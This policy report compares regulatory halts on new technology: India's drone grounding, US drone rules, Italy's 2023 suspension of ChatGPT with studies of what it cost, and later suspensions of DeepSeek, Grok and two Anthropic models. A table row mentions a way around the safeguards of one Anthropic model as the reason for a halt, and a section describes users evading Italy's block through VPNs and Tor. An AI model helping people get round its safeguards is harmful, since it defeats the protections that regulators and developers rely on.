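India grounded civilian drones in October 2014 until its aviation regulator had written rules for them. The rules took effect in December 2018, so this halt, unlike the ones against Uber, ended as officials had said it would. But the drafting was slow, much of the content was already in other countries' rules, and in 2021 the government scrapped many of the requirements India had added itself. In the United States, businesses waited nine and a half years for a general rule, and companies such as Amazon meanwhile moved test flights to other countries.

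### India's four years without rules

The Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), India's regulator, imposed the halt in a short public notice, *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)/ Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) for Civil Applications* (2014). It barred private organizations and individuals, but not government agencies, from launching drones in Indian civil airspace "for any purpose whatsoever." The DGCA was worried about security and collisions over crowded cities. It also noted that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, had not yet published standards for civilian drones.

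Anyone could check whether the DGCA had issued regulations, but only the DGCA could issue them, and it set itself no deadline.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Notice grounds civilian drones | October 7, 2014 | |
| First draft rules | April 21, 2016 | 18 months |
| Second draft rules | November 1, 2017 | 18 months |
| Final requirements published | August 27, 2018 | 10 months |
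| Requirements take effect | December 1, 2018 | 3 months |
| New rules replace them | March 12, 2021 | 27 months |
| More liberal Drone Rules replace those | August 25, 2021 | 5 months |

Regulators made little visible progress in the first 18 months. In March 2015 a junior aviation minister told Parliament that the DGCA was developing an interim guideline, according to Business Standard's *Use of Drones*. A year later a junior home minister repeated this answer almost word for word to the upper house (Rajya Sabha 2016).

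The first draft appeared seven weeks after that, and the public had a month to comment (Nijjar, *Regulating the Unmanned*, 2016). A critique from the Carnegie Endowment (2016), a think tank, called the draft both inadequate and heavy-handed. The DGCA took another 18 months to produce a second draft. The ministry hoped to finish the rules by the end of December 2017 (domain-b, *Draft norms for drones in India out; final rules by next year*, 2017) but missed that target by eight months.

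The second draft was also open for comment for a month, so formal consultation took up about two of the 50 months. It is harder to tell what officials did with the rest. The final requirements have the same file number as the 2014 notice, and the file had grown to a fourth volume by then. Officials probably spent some of the time getting other agencies to agree. The 2014 notice said that civilian flights would need approval from the defense authorities, the home ministry and other security agencies, and the final procedure gave several of them a role.

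### The rules of 2018 and 2021

The final text, DGCA's *Requirements for Operation of Civil Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* (2018), made drones legal but not easy to use. A photographer who wanted to import a five-kilogram drone and fly it had to:

1. get the telecommunications department's approval for the drone's radio equipment, unless that model already had it;
2. get import clearance from the DGCA, and then an import license from the trade authorities;
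3. register the drone and fit a fireproof plate with its number;
4. complete pilot training and get an operator permit, which required a security plan approved by another agency;
5. before each flight, get permission through an online platform called Digital Sky, file a flight plan a day ahead, obtain clearances from air traffic control and the air force, and notify the local police in writing.

The drone also needed a feature called No Permission–No Takeoff, which kept it on the ground until the platform had approved the flight. All flights had to be in daylight and within the pilot's sight. These limits ruled out most deliveries, although the ministry's top official had said in November 2017 that companies would be able to make them. The lightest drones were exempt from most of these steps if they stayed below 50 feet.

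In March 2021 the government replaced the requirements with new rules based on a June 2020 draft (Ministry of Civil Aviation, 2021). Those rules lasted five months. The government itself said that academics, startups and drone users found them restrictive and heavy on paperwork (DeshGujarat, *Govt of India announces Drone Rules 2021*, 2021).

The Drone Rules of August 2021 were much looser. Ministry of Civil Aviation's *The Drone Rules, 2021* (2022) reports that the number of forms fell from 25 to 5, and the kinds of fees from 72 to 4. It also reports that pilots no longer needed permission to fly below 400 feet in "green zones," areas away from airports and sensitive sites. The minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said the rules rested on "trust, self-certification and non-intrusive monitoring," according to JURIST's *India civil aviation ministry announces liberalized drone rules* (2021).

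These rules went from public draft to law in six weeks, between July 15 and August 25 (Mondaq). The comparison with the four years before 2018 is a little unfair, because by 2021 officials had older rules to cut down and years of complaints to guide them. Still, the speed suggests the drafting did not need four years.

### Nine years in the United States

American regulators restricted commercial drones without announcing a ban. In February 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*, a policy notice that required specific authority to fly a drone. A business could apply for an experimental certificate, but it did not allow paid work, and the FAA had issued only five. Some businesses had been flying under the looser guidance for model aircraft, but the notice clarified that this guidance applied only to hobbyists.

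The FAA was already considering a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, and it eventually adopted roughly that in Part 107, the general rule for drones under 55 pounds. But it did not propose the rule until February 2015, eight years after the notice, and the rule took effect on August 29, 2016 (Squire Patton Boggs, 2016).

Congress tried to speed up the rulemaking with a 2012 law that set deadlines. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the FAA had met 9 of the law's 17 requirements by December 2014, but not the one for a small-drone rule. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) forecast the final rule about two years after the legal deadline, and the FAA finished only slightly sooner than that. As with gene editing in Switzerland, setting a deadline was not enough to get the rule written on time.

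The 2012 law also let the government exempt particular operators while the FAA worked on the rule. The FAA granted the first six exemptions, all to film and television companies, in September 2014. It had granted 548 by June 9, 2015, and 1,201 by August 17, according to Transport Topics' *US Lags Behind Canada, France in Use of Commercial Drones*. From March 2015, exempted operators could fly below 200 feet in most of the country without applying for each block of airspace. The exemptions eased the halt almost two years before the rule replaced it. There was no similar exemption for private operators in India's notice.

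The FAA's head, Michael Huerta, told Congress that the United States had to move more slowly than other countries because it had far more air traffic. Heavy traffic is a fair reason for caution near airports, but a weaker reason to stop a small drone from photographing a farm. Canada had regulated drones since 1996 and Australia since 2002. France also had rules, and it had about 3,600 commercial operators in 2014. These countries had the advantage of starting before cheap drones were common, but their record makes it hard to argue that regulators needed a long halt to write workable rules.

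### Test flights in Canada and Britain

Amazon wanted to deliver packages by drone and needed to test its designs outdoors in wind and rain. It began talking to the FAA about this in early 2014. In Senate testimony, Amazon vice president Misener (2015, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*) said that permission took more than half a year and covered a specific drone. By the time it arrived in March 2015, Amazon had stopped testing that model.

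By then the company was flying newer designs in Britain and other countries. Misener told the senators that Amazon had never waited more than one or two months to start testing abroad. Foreign regulators also approved a whole category of drones, so engineers could change a design without applying again. A week later the Guardian revealed a test site in Canada (Geier, 2015, *The surprising place where Amazon is testing its drones*). *Amazon Conducts Drone Testing in Canada While U.S. Laws Move Slowly* (Weiss, 2015) places the site in British Columbia, about 2,000 feet from the American border.

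Like Amazon, the Boeing subsidiary Insitu tested abroad, flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight in Denmark in May 2015. One of the six test sites that the FAA had chosen to support American drone research even had a location in Iceland. The test site's director told the GAO that approval there could take as little as 10 days, compared with more than 90 in the United States.

This is better evidence of displacement than anything from the EU's pause on GM crops, because the same company did the same work elsewhere and named the regulator's delay as the reason. But Misener was lobbying for looser rules and gave no figures for the jobs or spending that had moved. Amazon also kept a large indoor laboratory in Seattle.

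Amazon moved only its testing abroad, because no country where it had warehouses yet allowed drone deliveries. Some of that work stayed abroad even after Part 107, which still required ordinary flights to stay within sight. Amazon made its first delivery to a customer near Cambridge, England, in December 2016, more than three months after the American rule took effect.

### Spain and Kenya

Spain let companies fly while it was still writing its permanent rules. In April 2014 its aviation safety agency announced that commercial drone flights were illegal and always had been. In July the government issued a decree with temporary rules that let operators of drones up to 25 kilograms work after filing a declaration with the agency. The permanent regulation followed in December 2017. Spain took almost as long as India to settle its rules, but its companies were grounded for about three months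 instead of four years.

Kenya kept most private drones grounded from early 2015. Its first regulations appeared in 2018, but Parliament annulled them that year, and a second set did not take effect until 2020. Swiss officials did not make a second attempt at their coexistence rules for GM crops.

### Unlawful flights, sales and domestic makers

India's notice barred people from flying drones but not from buying them, because the country's aircraft rules did not cover sales. The lawyers Huttler, Mullick and colleagues (May 2016) wrote that drones were increasingly popular in India and easy to find online. In March 2016 the home ministry told Parliament that it had received reports of drones flying without permission.

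Nobody seems to have counted the unlawful flights. The 2021 rules suggest that the government knew of many unregistered drones, since they let owners register a drone already in the country if it was an approved model and the owner had a tax-paid invoice and a number from an earlier disclosure scheme. Without a count of the drones in use before 2018, later registrations can't show how much legalization increased flying and how much it just led existing owners to register.

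Unauthorized flying was a serious problem in the United States too. A drone nearly hit a New York police helicopter, and another came dangerously close to a regional jet over Florida. The FAA received 97 incident reports in February and March 2015, up from 3 in the same months of 2014. It attributed the rise to greater awareness, though the GAO could not tell how much of the rise this explained. Hobbyists could fly legally throughout the halt on commercial flights, so the halt did little to keep drones out of the air.

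More than 400,000 American hobbyists had registered by the spring of 2016 (India Legal, 2016). The number of certified pilots is a better measure of commercial flying, and the FAA had certified more than 100,000 within two years of Part 107. Cheaper and better drones account for some of that growth, but the FAA could hardly have approved so many operators one at a time.

Indian manufacturers could still sell to the government during the halt. The defense minister, Manohar Parrikar, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that licensed companies could make drones for military use. Ideaforge, a Mumbai drone maker, welcomed the second draft of the rules in 2017, according to FactorDaily's *Future-ready regulation is India's first step towards widescale drones adoption*.

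The industry was tiny even after legalization, with sales of 600 million rupees (about $8 million) in the year to March 2021. The aviation ministry predicted that the Drone Rules and a new subsidy would raise this to more than 9 billion rupees within three years. Growth on that scale would not show the effect of the looser rules alone, because the subsidy was worth 1.2 billion rupees over three years, twice the industry's annual sales, and India also protected domestic makers by banning most imports of finished drones in February 2022.

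### Borrowed rules and homegrown ones

Much of India's 2018 text has close foreign equivalents, including its weight limits. It divides drones into five classes at 250 grams, 2 kilograms, 25 kilograms and 150 kilograms. The GAO's comparison lists France's limits as 4.4, 55 and 331 pounds, which match India's upper three. The United States had used 250 grams as its registration threshold since December 2015. The DGCA may have had its own reasons for choosing these four limits, but other countries used them first.

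The DGCA was also open about wanting to follow others. In its 2014 notice, it described a plan to "globally harmonize" the regulations. The first draft, DGCA's *Guidelines for obtaining Unique Identification Number (UIN)* (2016), cites two ICAO documents, one of them from 2011, three years before the halt.

The No Permission–No Takeoff requirement has no counterpart in the four sets of foreign rules that the GAO examined, and India had more trouble implementing it than any other part of its rules. In January 2022, three years after the requirements took effect, the aviation ministry was still developing the online platform. It planned to introduce the takeoff lock later, with six months' notice. The 2021 rules kept the weight limits unchanged.

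American officials also studied other countries' rules. The FAA's proposal drew on Canada's approach and included a chart comparing the two, according to Robohub's *FAA regulations draw inspiration from Canada, but miss key aspect* (2015). The GAO found that the proposed limits were broadly similar to those in Australia, Canada, France and Britain. This similarity doesn't prove that the FAA copied them, since drones everywhere had trouble detecting other aircraft, and requiring operators to keep their drones in sight was the obvious solution.

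The FAA had learned less from its own test sites. They opened between April and August 2014, only months before the FAA published its proposal, and had hosted about 195 flights by March 2015. Because the FAA gave the sites no money, it believed it could not tell them what to study. Operators of three sites complained that the FAA's list of suggested topics was too broad to guide them, and operators of five said companies gained little by using the sites.

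A halt on flying also cuts off much of the experience that regulators could learn from. India's most useful domestic evidence came from the complaints of people trying to work under its rules, and few could complain until the halt ended. Regulators can avoid this problem by copying the rules of a country that has let drones fly. But foreign rules could not settle how India's security agencies should vet drone owners, and the DGCA may have needed time to work that out. In 2018 it required many applicants to get security clearance from the home ministry, and in 2021 the government abolished that step for every registration and license.

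## What did Italy's suspension of ChatGPT change, and what did it cost?

Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023. They got it back after OpenAI gave people in Europe more information about how it used their data, and a way to object. The regulator won these concessions within weeks because it was enforcing an existing privacy law. But a court annulled the fine that followed, so the case left no binding ruling on what AI companies may do with personal data. Researchers disagree about what the suspension cost. The most striking estimate, that Italian programmers' output halved for two days, comes from a paper since replaced by its authors.

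### The emergency order

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports about the bug, according to its later decision (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024). On March 30 it issued an emergency order.

The order temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, but it did not tell anyone to block a website. ChatGPT has to process whatever its users type, so OpenAI could hardly obey the order and keep serving Italy, and on March 31 it blocked Italian internet addresses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done to comply. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

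The bug prompted the inquiry, but the main objection in the Garante's order was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to use personal data. The Garante also objected that OpenAI told people too little about what it did with their data, that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about them, and that nobody checked whether its users were children.

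The order came as a surprise, and Bertomeu and colleagues found no earlier press report of a looming ban. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, objected to the order because many companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work, and he hoped they would soon have it back. The Garante is independent of the government, so it did not need his agreement.

### What OpenAI had to do

On April 11 the Garante set the conditions OpenAI had to meet to have the order lifted. Its announcement, *ChatGPT* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023), gives a deadline for each.

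| Condition | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to Italians before they sign up | April 30 | OpenAI published one for users and non-users, in Italy and elsewhere |
| Stop citing the contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and cite consent or "legitimate interest" instead | April 30 | OpenAI chose legitimate interest |
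| Let people have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction is technically impossible | April 30 | OpenAI offered erasure and said it could not yet make corrections |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | April 30 | OpenAI opened an online form to everyone in Europe |
| Ask users in Italy how old they are | April 30 | OpenAI added the question |
| Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet | May 15 | The Garante later accused OpenAI of not having done so |
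| Introduce a system that verifies ages and keeps out children under 13, and teenagers without parental consent | Plan by May 31, system by September 30 | The service returned before this was due |

ChatGPT came back on April 28, two days before the main deadline and 17 days after the Garante had set its conditions.

OpenAI had to concede little on the most serious objection. In its March order, the Garante questioned whether the company could lawfully train on personal data. In April, it required only that OpenAI cite a different legal ground, and it kept the right to examine that choice later. OpenAI could cite "legitimate interest," which allows a company to use data without asking first if its reasons outweigh people's interest in privacy. OpenAI did not have to ask anyone for consent or retrain a model.

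The age check was also weak at first. The Garante accepted a system that relied on the age users entered, so a ten-year-old could get past it by typing a false birth date. The regulator put off real verification until September because that was harder to build.

The notice and the right to object were more valuable, partly because OpenAI extended them beyond Italy. The Garante had authority only over data about people in Italy. But the GDPR applies throughout the EU, and other national authorities could have made the same demands, so OpenAI had good reason to make the same changes across Europe. Even people who had never used ChatGPT could now ask OpenAI not to train on information about them.

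### The fine of 2024

The inquiry continued after the Garante lifted the suspension. The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024, and the company answered in writing and at a hearing. On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The decision became public on December 20. Chiara (2025) asked in the subtitle of *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* whether this was the last episode of the saga.

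The Garante found five violations:

- OpenAI had not notified it of the data breach of March 20, 2023.
- The company had not identified a legal ground for training on personal data before it started doing so.
- Its privacy policy did not tell people enough.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new campaign, this time lasting six months. It said it considered OpenAI's "cooperative stance" when setting the fine, according to Pe and Pollina of Reuters, so a less cooperative company might have paid more. OpenAI complained that the regulator's approach "undermines Italy's AI ambitions" and went to court.

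In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision, including the campaign.

### Why the court annulled it

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), is based entirely on the finding that by November 2024 the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

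Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop," a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one regulator, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. A company with no establishment in the EU does not get this benefit, and every national authority can act against it. OpenAI moved from one situation to the other while the case was under way:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, with no establishment in the EU |
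| March 24, 2023 | OpenAI forms an Irish subsidiary |
| March 30, 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
| January 26, 2024 | The Garante sends its charges |
| February 15, 2024 | The Irish authority recognizes the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| November 2, 2024 | The Garante imposes the fine |

The court accepted that the Garante was entitled to bring the charges in January 2024. The dispute was about what should have happened after February 15. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it sent Ireland only the part of the file on continuing violations.

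The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Board advised that if a company sets up its main establishment in an EU country during a case, the case should move to that country's authority unless there is already a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion's stated subject is "mainly" continuing violations, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only." She also thought the Garante's distinction unworkable because it is often unclear whether a violation has ended, and a court would have to examine the merits just to determine which authority was in charge. Other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

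Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations now. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take them up, so the file "merely changes hands." In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) doubt that Ireland has the power to do so. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before it had an establishment in Ireland. If they are right, no authority in Europe can punish what OpenAI did at the launch, and other foreign companies could escape pending fines by opening an office in time. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. The judge's reading of the 2019 opinion is reasonable, but she does not explain how Ireland would acquire power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had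 an office there.

No one seems to have appealed the annulment. In March 2026 the Garante could not yet decide whether to appeal because it had not seen the court's reasons, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The full reasons became available on May 28, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports. In November 2026 the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment.

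The court annulled the fine but not the 2023 suspension, which OpenAI had not asked it to review. The court also noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. A regulator could therefore still issue an emergency order against a company whose European base is in another country, but it would generally have to leave the final decision to that country's authority.

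### Did programmers' output fall by half?

The suspension gave economists a rare chance to study what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool. Three weeks after it began, Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a study of users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used difference-in-differences to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France.

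Their headline finding is that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. "Output" here means releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. For each user and each day, the researchers recorded a 1 if the user had published at least one release and a 0 if not. The average was 0.024, so on a typical day 24 out of every 1,000 developers published something. The estimated effect of losing ChatGPT was −0.012, or 12 fewer developers per 1,000. Dividing one by the other gives the percentage:

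−0.012 ÷ 0.024 = −0.5, or a fall of 50%

That is a large relative fall, but few people publish a release on any given day. The estimate covers only users who listed an employer or other organization on their profile, about 960 of the Italians. For them, a fall of 0.012 means roughly 12 fewer people publishing a release each day. The estimate's standard error of 0.005 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.022 to −0.002, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 91%.

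Kreitmeir and Raschky found no statistically significant change in users' total activity or in two broader measures of coding work. Users who listed no organization showed no significant change in releases either. By that Wednesday, the difference in releases had almost disappeared. The drop in releases is therefore weak evidence that Italian programmers got half as much done, even for two days. It fits at least as well with a few companies delaying a release until later in the week.

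### Getting around the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the fall was brief because Italians found ways to keep using ChatGPT. The easiest was a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country so it appears to come from there. Another was Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations.

The researchers used figures from other EU countries to estimate what Italy's would have been without the suspension. On Monday, April 3, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate, on a scale where 100 is the highest level of interest in the period. Over the week, they averaged 21 points above it. The scale measures interest relative to that peak, not the share of all Italian searches that were about VPNs, and people who searched for a VPN did not necessarily use one.

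The Tor data count actual users. The number of Italians who connected through Tor "bridges," unlisted entry points that are harder for websites and firewalls to recognize, rose by about 10% over the week, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. Most people who wanted to get around the block probably used a VPN, because Tor is slow, but the researchers had no daily figures on VPN use.

Some Italians kept using ChatGPT during the suspension by connecting through foreign IP addresses. This was an unusual form of displacement, since they used the same product from the same company and changed only how they reached it. The order applied to OpenAI and not to its users, and OpenAI could comply by blocking Italian addresses even though some people got around the block.

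Employees had fewer ways around the block than people working at home. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many companies do not let staff install a VPN on the office network. That may be why releases fell only among developers who belonged to an organization, although it does not explain why their releases recovered by midweek.

### The larger studies of programmers

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one that reached a quite different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. It compared the four working days before the suspension with the first four after it, stopping before the Easter holiday.

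Losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work. However, the share of developers who closed an "issue" (a bug report or request from a project's users) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or by almost a third.

Less experienced developers, defined as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to do productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain in accepted changes held up after correction for testing many outcomes at once, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

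One possible reason is that ChatGPT's programming advice was often wrong in early 2023, and beginners were less able to notice. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and people who read the answers missed those errors 39% of the time. Beginners may also have been playing with ChatGPT instead of working. The GitHub data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show who used ChatGPT or what for.

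Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week suspension until four weeks after it. Output in Italy, measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to add code to a project, fell by 6.4% while ChatGPT was unavailable, and it fell most among beginners. The number of programming languages that developers used for the first time also fell, by 8.4%.

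These effects are small in absolute terms. The Italians averaged about six such actions a week, so a 6.4% fall is one fewer action every two and a half weeks. But that figure is an average over everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of Italian developers were using it and none of them bypassed the block, the fall among those users would have been about 26%. A field experiment that Bonabi and colleagues cite found a gain of about that size from GitHub Copilot, a specialized coding assistant, so the estimate is at least plausible.

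Their third result is harder to interpret. Developers' reviews, issue reports and discussions, which the researchers call knowledge sharing, rose by 9.6% after ChatGPT returned. As they describe it, their model compares the weeks after the suspension with the weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so regaining access should only have returned knowledge sharing to its earlier level. The rise might come from people using ChatGPT more than before, catching up on postponed discussions, or something unrelated.

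### What happened to share prices and trading

Bertomeu and colleagues compared listed Italian companies in industries exposed to ChatGPT with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. They measured an industry's exposure by how many of its tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. The exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to the others while ChatGPT was unavailable, and smaller and newer companies lost more. In *A cautionary tale* (2023), an announcement from his university, WashU, Jeremy Bertomeu explained that the technology was cheap to adopt and helped small firms compete with much larger ones.

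The paper found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole, although the announcement presents the ban as having hurt the economy. The paper compares some companies with others, so it shows at most which ones did worse.

Four weeks without a chatbot also can't directly explain a 9% loss. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Either investors were worried about something longer-lasting, such as further restrictions on AI in Italy, or the fall had another cause. The share prices of exposed companies did not clearly recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back. The researchers take this as a sign that investors had lost confidence in how Italy would regulate AI, but it is also what one would expect if the suspension had little to do with the fall. To test whether these companies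 react badly to any Italian trouble, the researchers examined the days around the rating agency Moody's decision in August 2022 to lower its outlook for Italian government debt, and found no similar drop. That makes this explanation less likely but does not rule out an effect from other news in April 2023.

The findings on financial analysts are more convincing because the researchers could compare analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same company, so whatever was happening to the company affected both groups. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, concentrates on this evidence. During the suspension, the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text, and the analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than their foreign counterparts. The drop was larger among analysts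 who appeared to have used AI in earlier reports. Forecasts also became less accurate.

Trading in Italian shares also became slightly more expensive, because the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell a share widened. This usually happens when some investors know less than others. The gap widened less for companies with many foreign shareholders, who still had access to ChatGPT.

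### Why the results differ

| Study | Compared with | Period | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Whether a developer published a release |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | Whether a developer did productive work, and whether others accepted it |
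| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | How many code contributions a developer made |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Similar companies in Europe | The four weeks of the suspension | Share prices, forecasts and trading |

The two large GitHub studies probably disagree mainly because they cover periods of different lengths. A beginner who loses ChatGPT might well write more code for a few days, because they no longer spend time consulting it and fixing its faulty answers. Over a month, the same person may get stuck on problems that ChatGPT would have helped with. The second version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study is consistent with this explanation, since the beginners' gains were already shrinking by the end of the first week. Bonabi and colleagues make a similar point about short periods, noting that software projects go through repeated cycles of design, testing and feedback.

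The studies also measure activity differently. The second Kreitmeir and Raschky study mostly records whether someone was active on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues count every contribution. If a developer goes from ten changes a day to five, the contribution count halves but the daily activity measure stays the same. Neither is a good measure of the code's value.

The longer study is the better guide to how a month without ChatGPT affected programmers, and it suggests a small but real loss. All the GitHub studies probably understate the effect of losing AI help entirely, since Copilot remained available and VPNs were easy to get. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's chatbot Bard as an alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that it did not launch in the EU until July 2023.

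Four weeks is too short to show the effects of a long suspension. In early April the press already expected ChatGPT to return, so companies had little reason to move staff abroad or redesign their work. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and few businesses depended on it. A suspension of the same length would probably do more harm once more of them did. A longer one, though, would give people time to switch to other tools, which would reduce the harm.

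None of these studies measured the suspension's benefits, including how many people asked OpenAI to stop using their data, how many children the age question kept out, and what either was worth. A complete account would need to weigh those benefits against the lost code and the missing forecasts.

### Concessions without a precedent

The evidence that the suspension caused the concessions is unusually good. OpenAI made the changes within weeks, they closely matched the Garante's list, and the company needed them to return to the Italian market. The Cross-Border Data Forum, whose article is otherwise scathing about Europe's failure to enforce its privacy law against AI companies, agrees that the regulator "forced the issue."

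The Italian order probably did not prompt OpenAI to establish itself in Europe, although the same article credits pressure from European regulators with that decision and argues that the company would not have made it voluntarily. OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary six days before the order and four days after the data breach, so it must have been planning the move already. Even without the order, it might have published a better privacy notice within a year or two as its European business grew. The suspension most likely brought the changes forward and made them more specific.

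The suspension had much less lasting legal effect. The Garante's fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT, and it no longer stands. Cross-Border Data Forum considers the underlying violations hard to dispute, but no court has confirmed them. The Italian case also doesn't settle whether an AI company may train on personal data under "legitimate interest", because the Garante let OpenAI choose that ground without approving it and the court did not rule on the question.

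## How have later suspensions of AI services ended?

Most AI suspensions since 2024 ended much as Italy's suspension of ChatGPT did. The company changed something, the halt ended within weeks or months, and no new law followed. The main exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. In January 2025 its maker told Italy's privacy regulator that EU privacy law did not apply to it, but by the end of April the company had met most of South Korea's demands.

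| Halt | Trigger | Length | Main demand | What the company conceded | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI training on Europeans' posts, from June 2024 | Privacy complaints | 11 months | Wait while regulators examine the plan | Clearer notices, an easier way to object, data filters | EU guidance, but no new law |
| DeepSeek in Italy, from January 2025 | Privacy inquiry | No sign of an end | Stop processing Italians' data | Removal of the app from stores, but not of the website | None |
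| DeepSeek in South Korea, from February 2025 | Privacy inquiry | 10 weeks | Fix privacy violations | A Korean privacy policy, opt-outs, age checks | None |
| Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, from January 2026 | Sexualized images of real people | Up to about 3 weeks | Prevent such images | Promises to restrict image editing | None tied to the blocks |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026 | A way around Fable's safeguards | 19 days | Keep foreigners from using the models without a license | A new filter and closer cooperation with the government | An unpublished framework, which the president had ordered before the halt |

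### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek released its app worldwide in January 2025. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent the company questions on January 31. By February 10 DeepSeek had named a Korean law firm as its local agent, and it admitted neglecting some Korean privacy rules. The commission expected the fixes to take time and recommended a halt in the meantime, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. DeepSeek agreed, and its app was unavailable in Korean app stores from the evening of February 15.

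The suspension stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the service through a web browser. Officials asked these users not to enter personal information.

The commission found that DeepSeek had been sending whatever users typed to Volcano, a cloud platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. DeepSeek's privacy policy was not available in Korean, and users could not stop the company from training on their conversations. The company claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had no way to tell which users were children. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* lists what the commission asked for, including a legal basis for sending data abroad, the destruction of prompts already sent to Volcano, and a domestic representative.

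DeepSeek had fixed several of these problems during the inspection, and the app returned on April 28, five days after the commission's decision. The new policy was in Korean and let users refuse both the transfer of their data and its use for training. Data could still leave the country, since the policy named three recipients in China and one in the United States. The demand that DeepSeek delete the old prompts was the hardest for an outsider to check. The commission had not yet verified the deletion, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

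The halt was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because the regulator had proposed it while investigating DeepSeek. Nam Seok, the official in charge of the investigation, called it voluntary and let the company decide when to resume. That freedom made it easier for DeepSeek to agree to the halt.

### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on January 28, 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed its app from the Italian stores, and was not subject to the EU's privacy law. On January 30 the regulator ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), rejects DeepSeek's argument because people in Italy could plainly use the service. It lists several violations, including storing Italians' data in China without the safeguards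 that EU law requires.

The Garante called the restriction "definitive" but left further decisions until the end of its inquiry. It did not set conditions for lifting the order, though it had set them for ChatGPT in April 2023.

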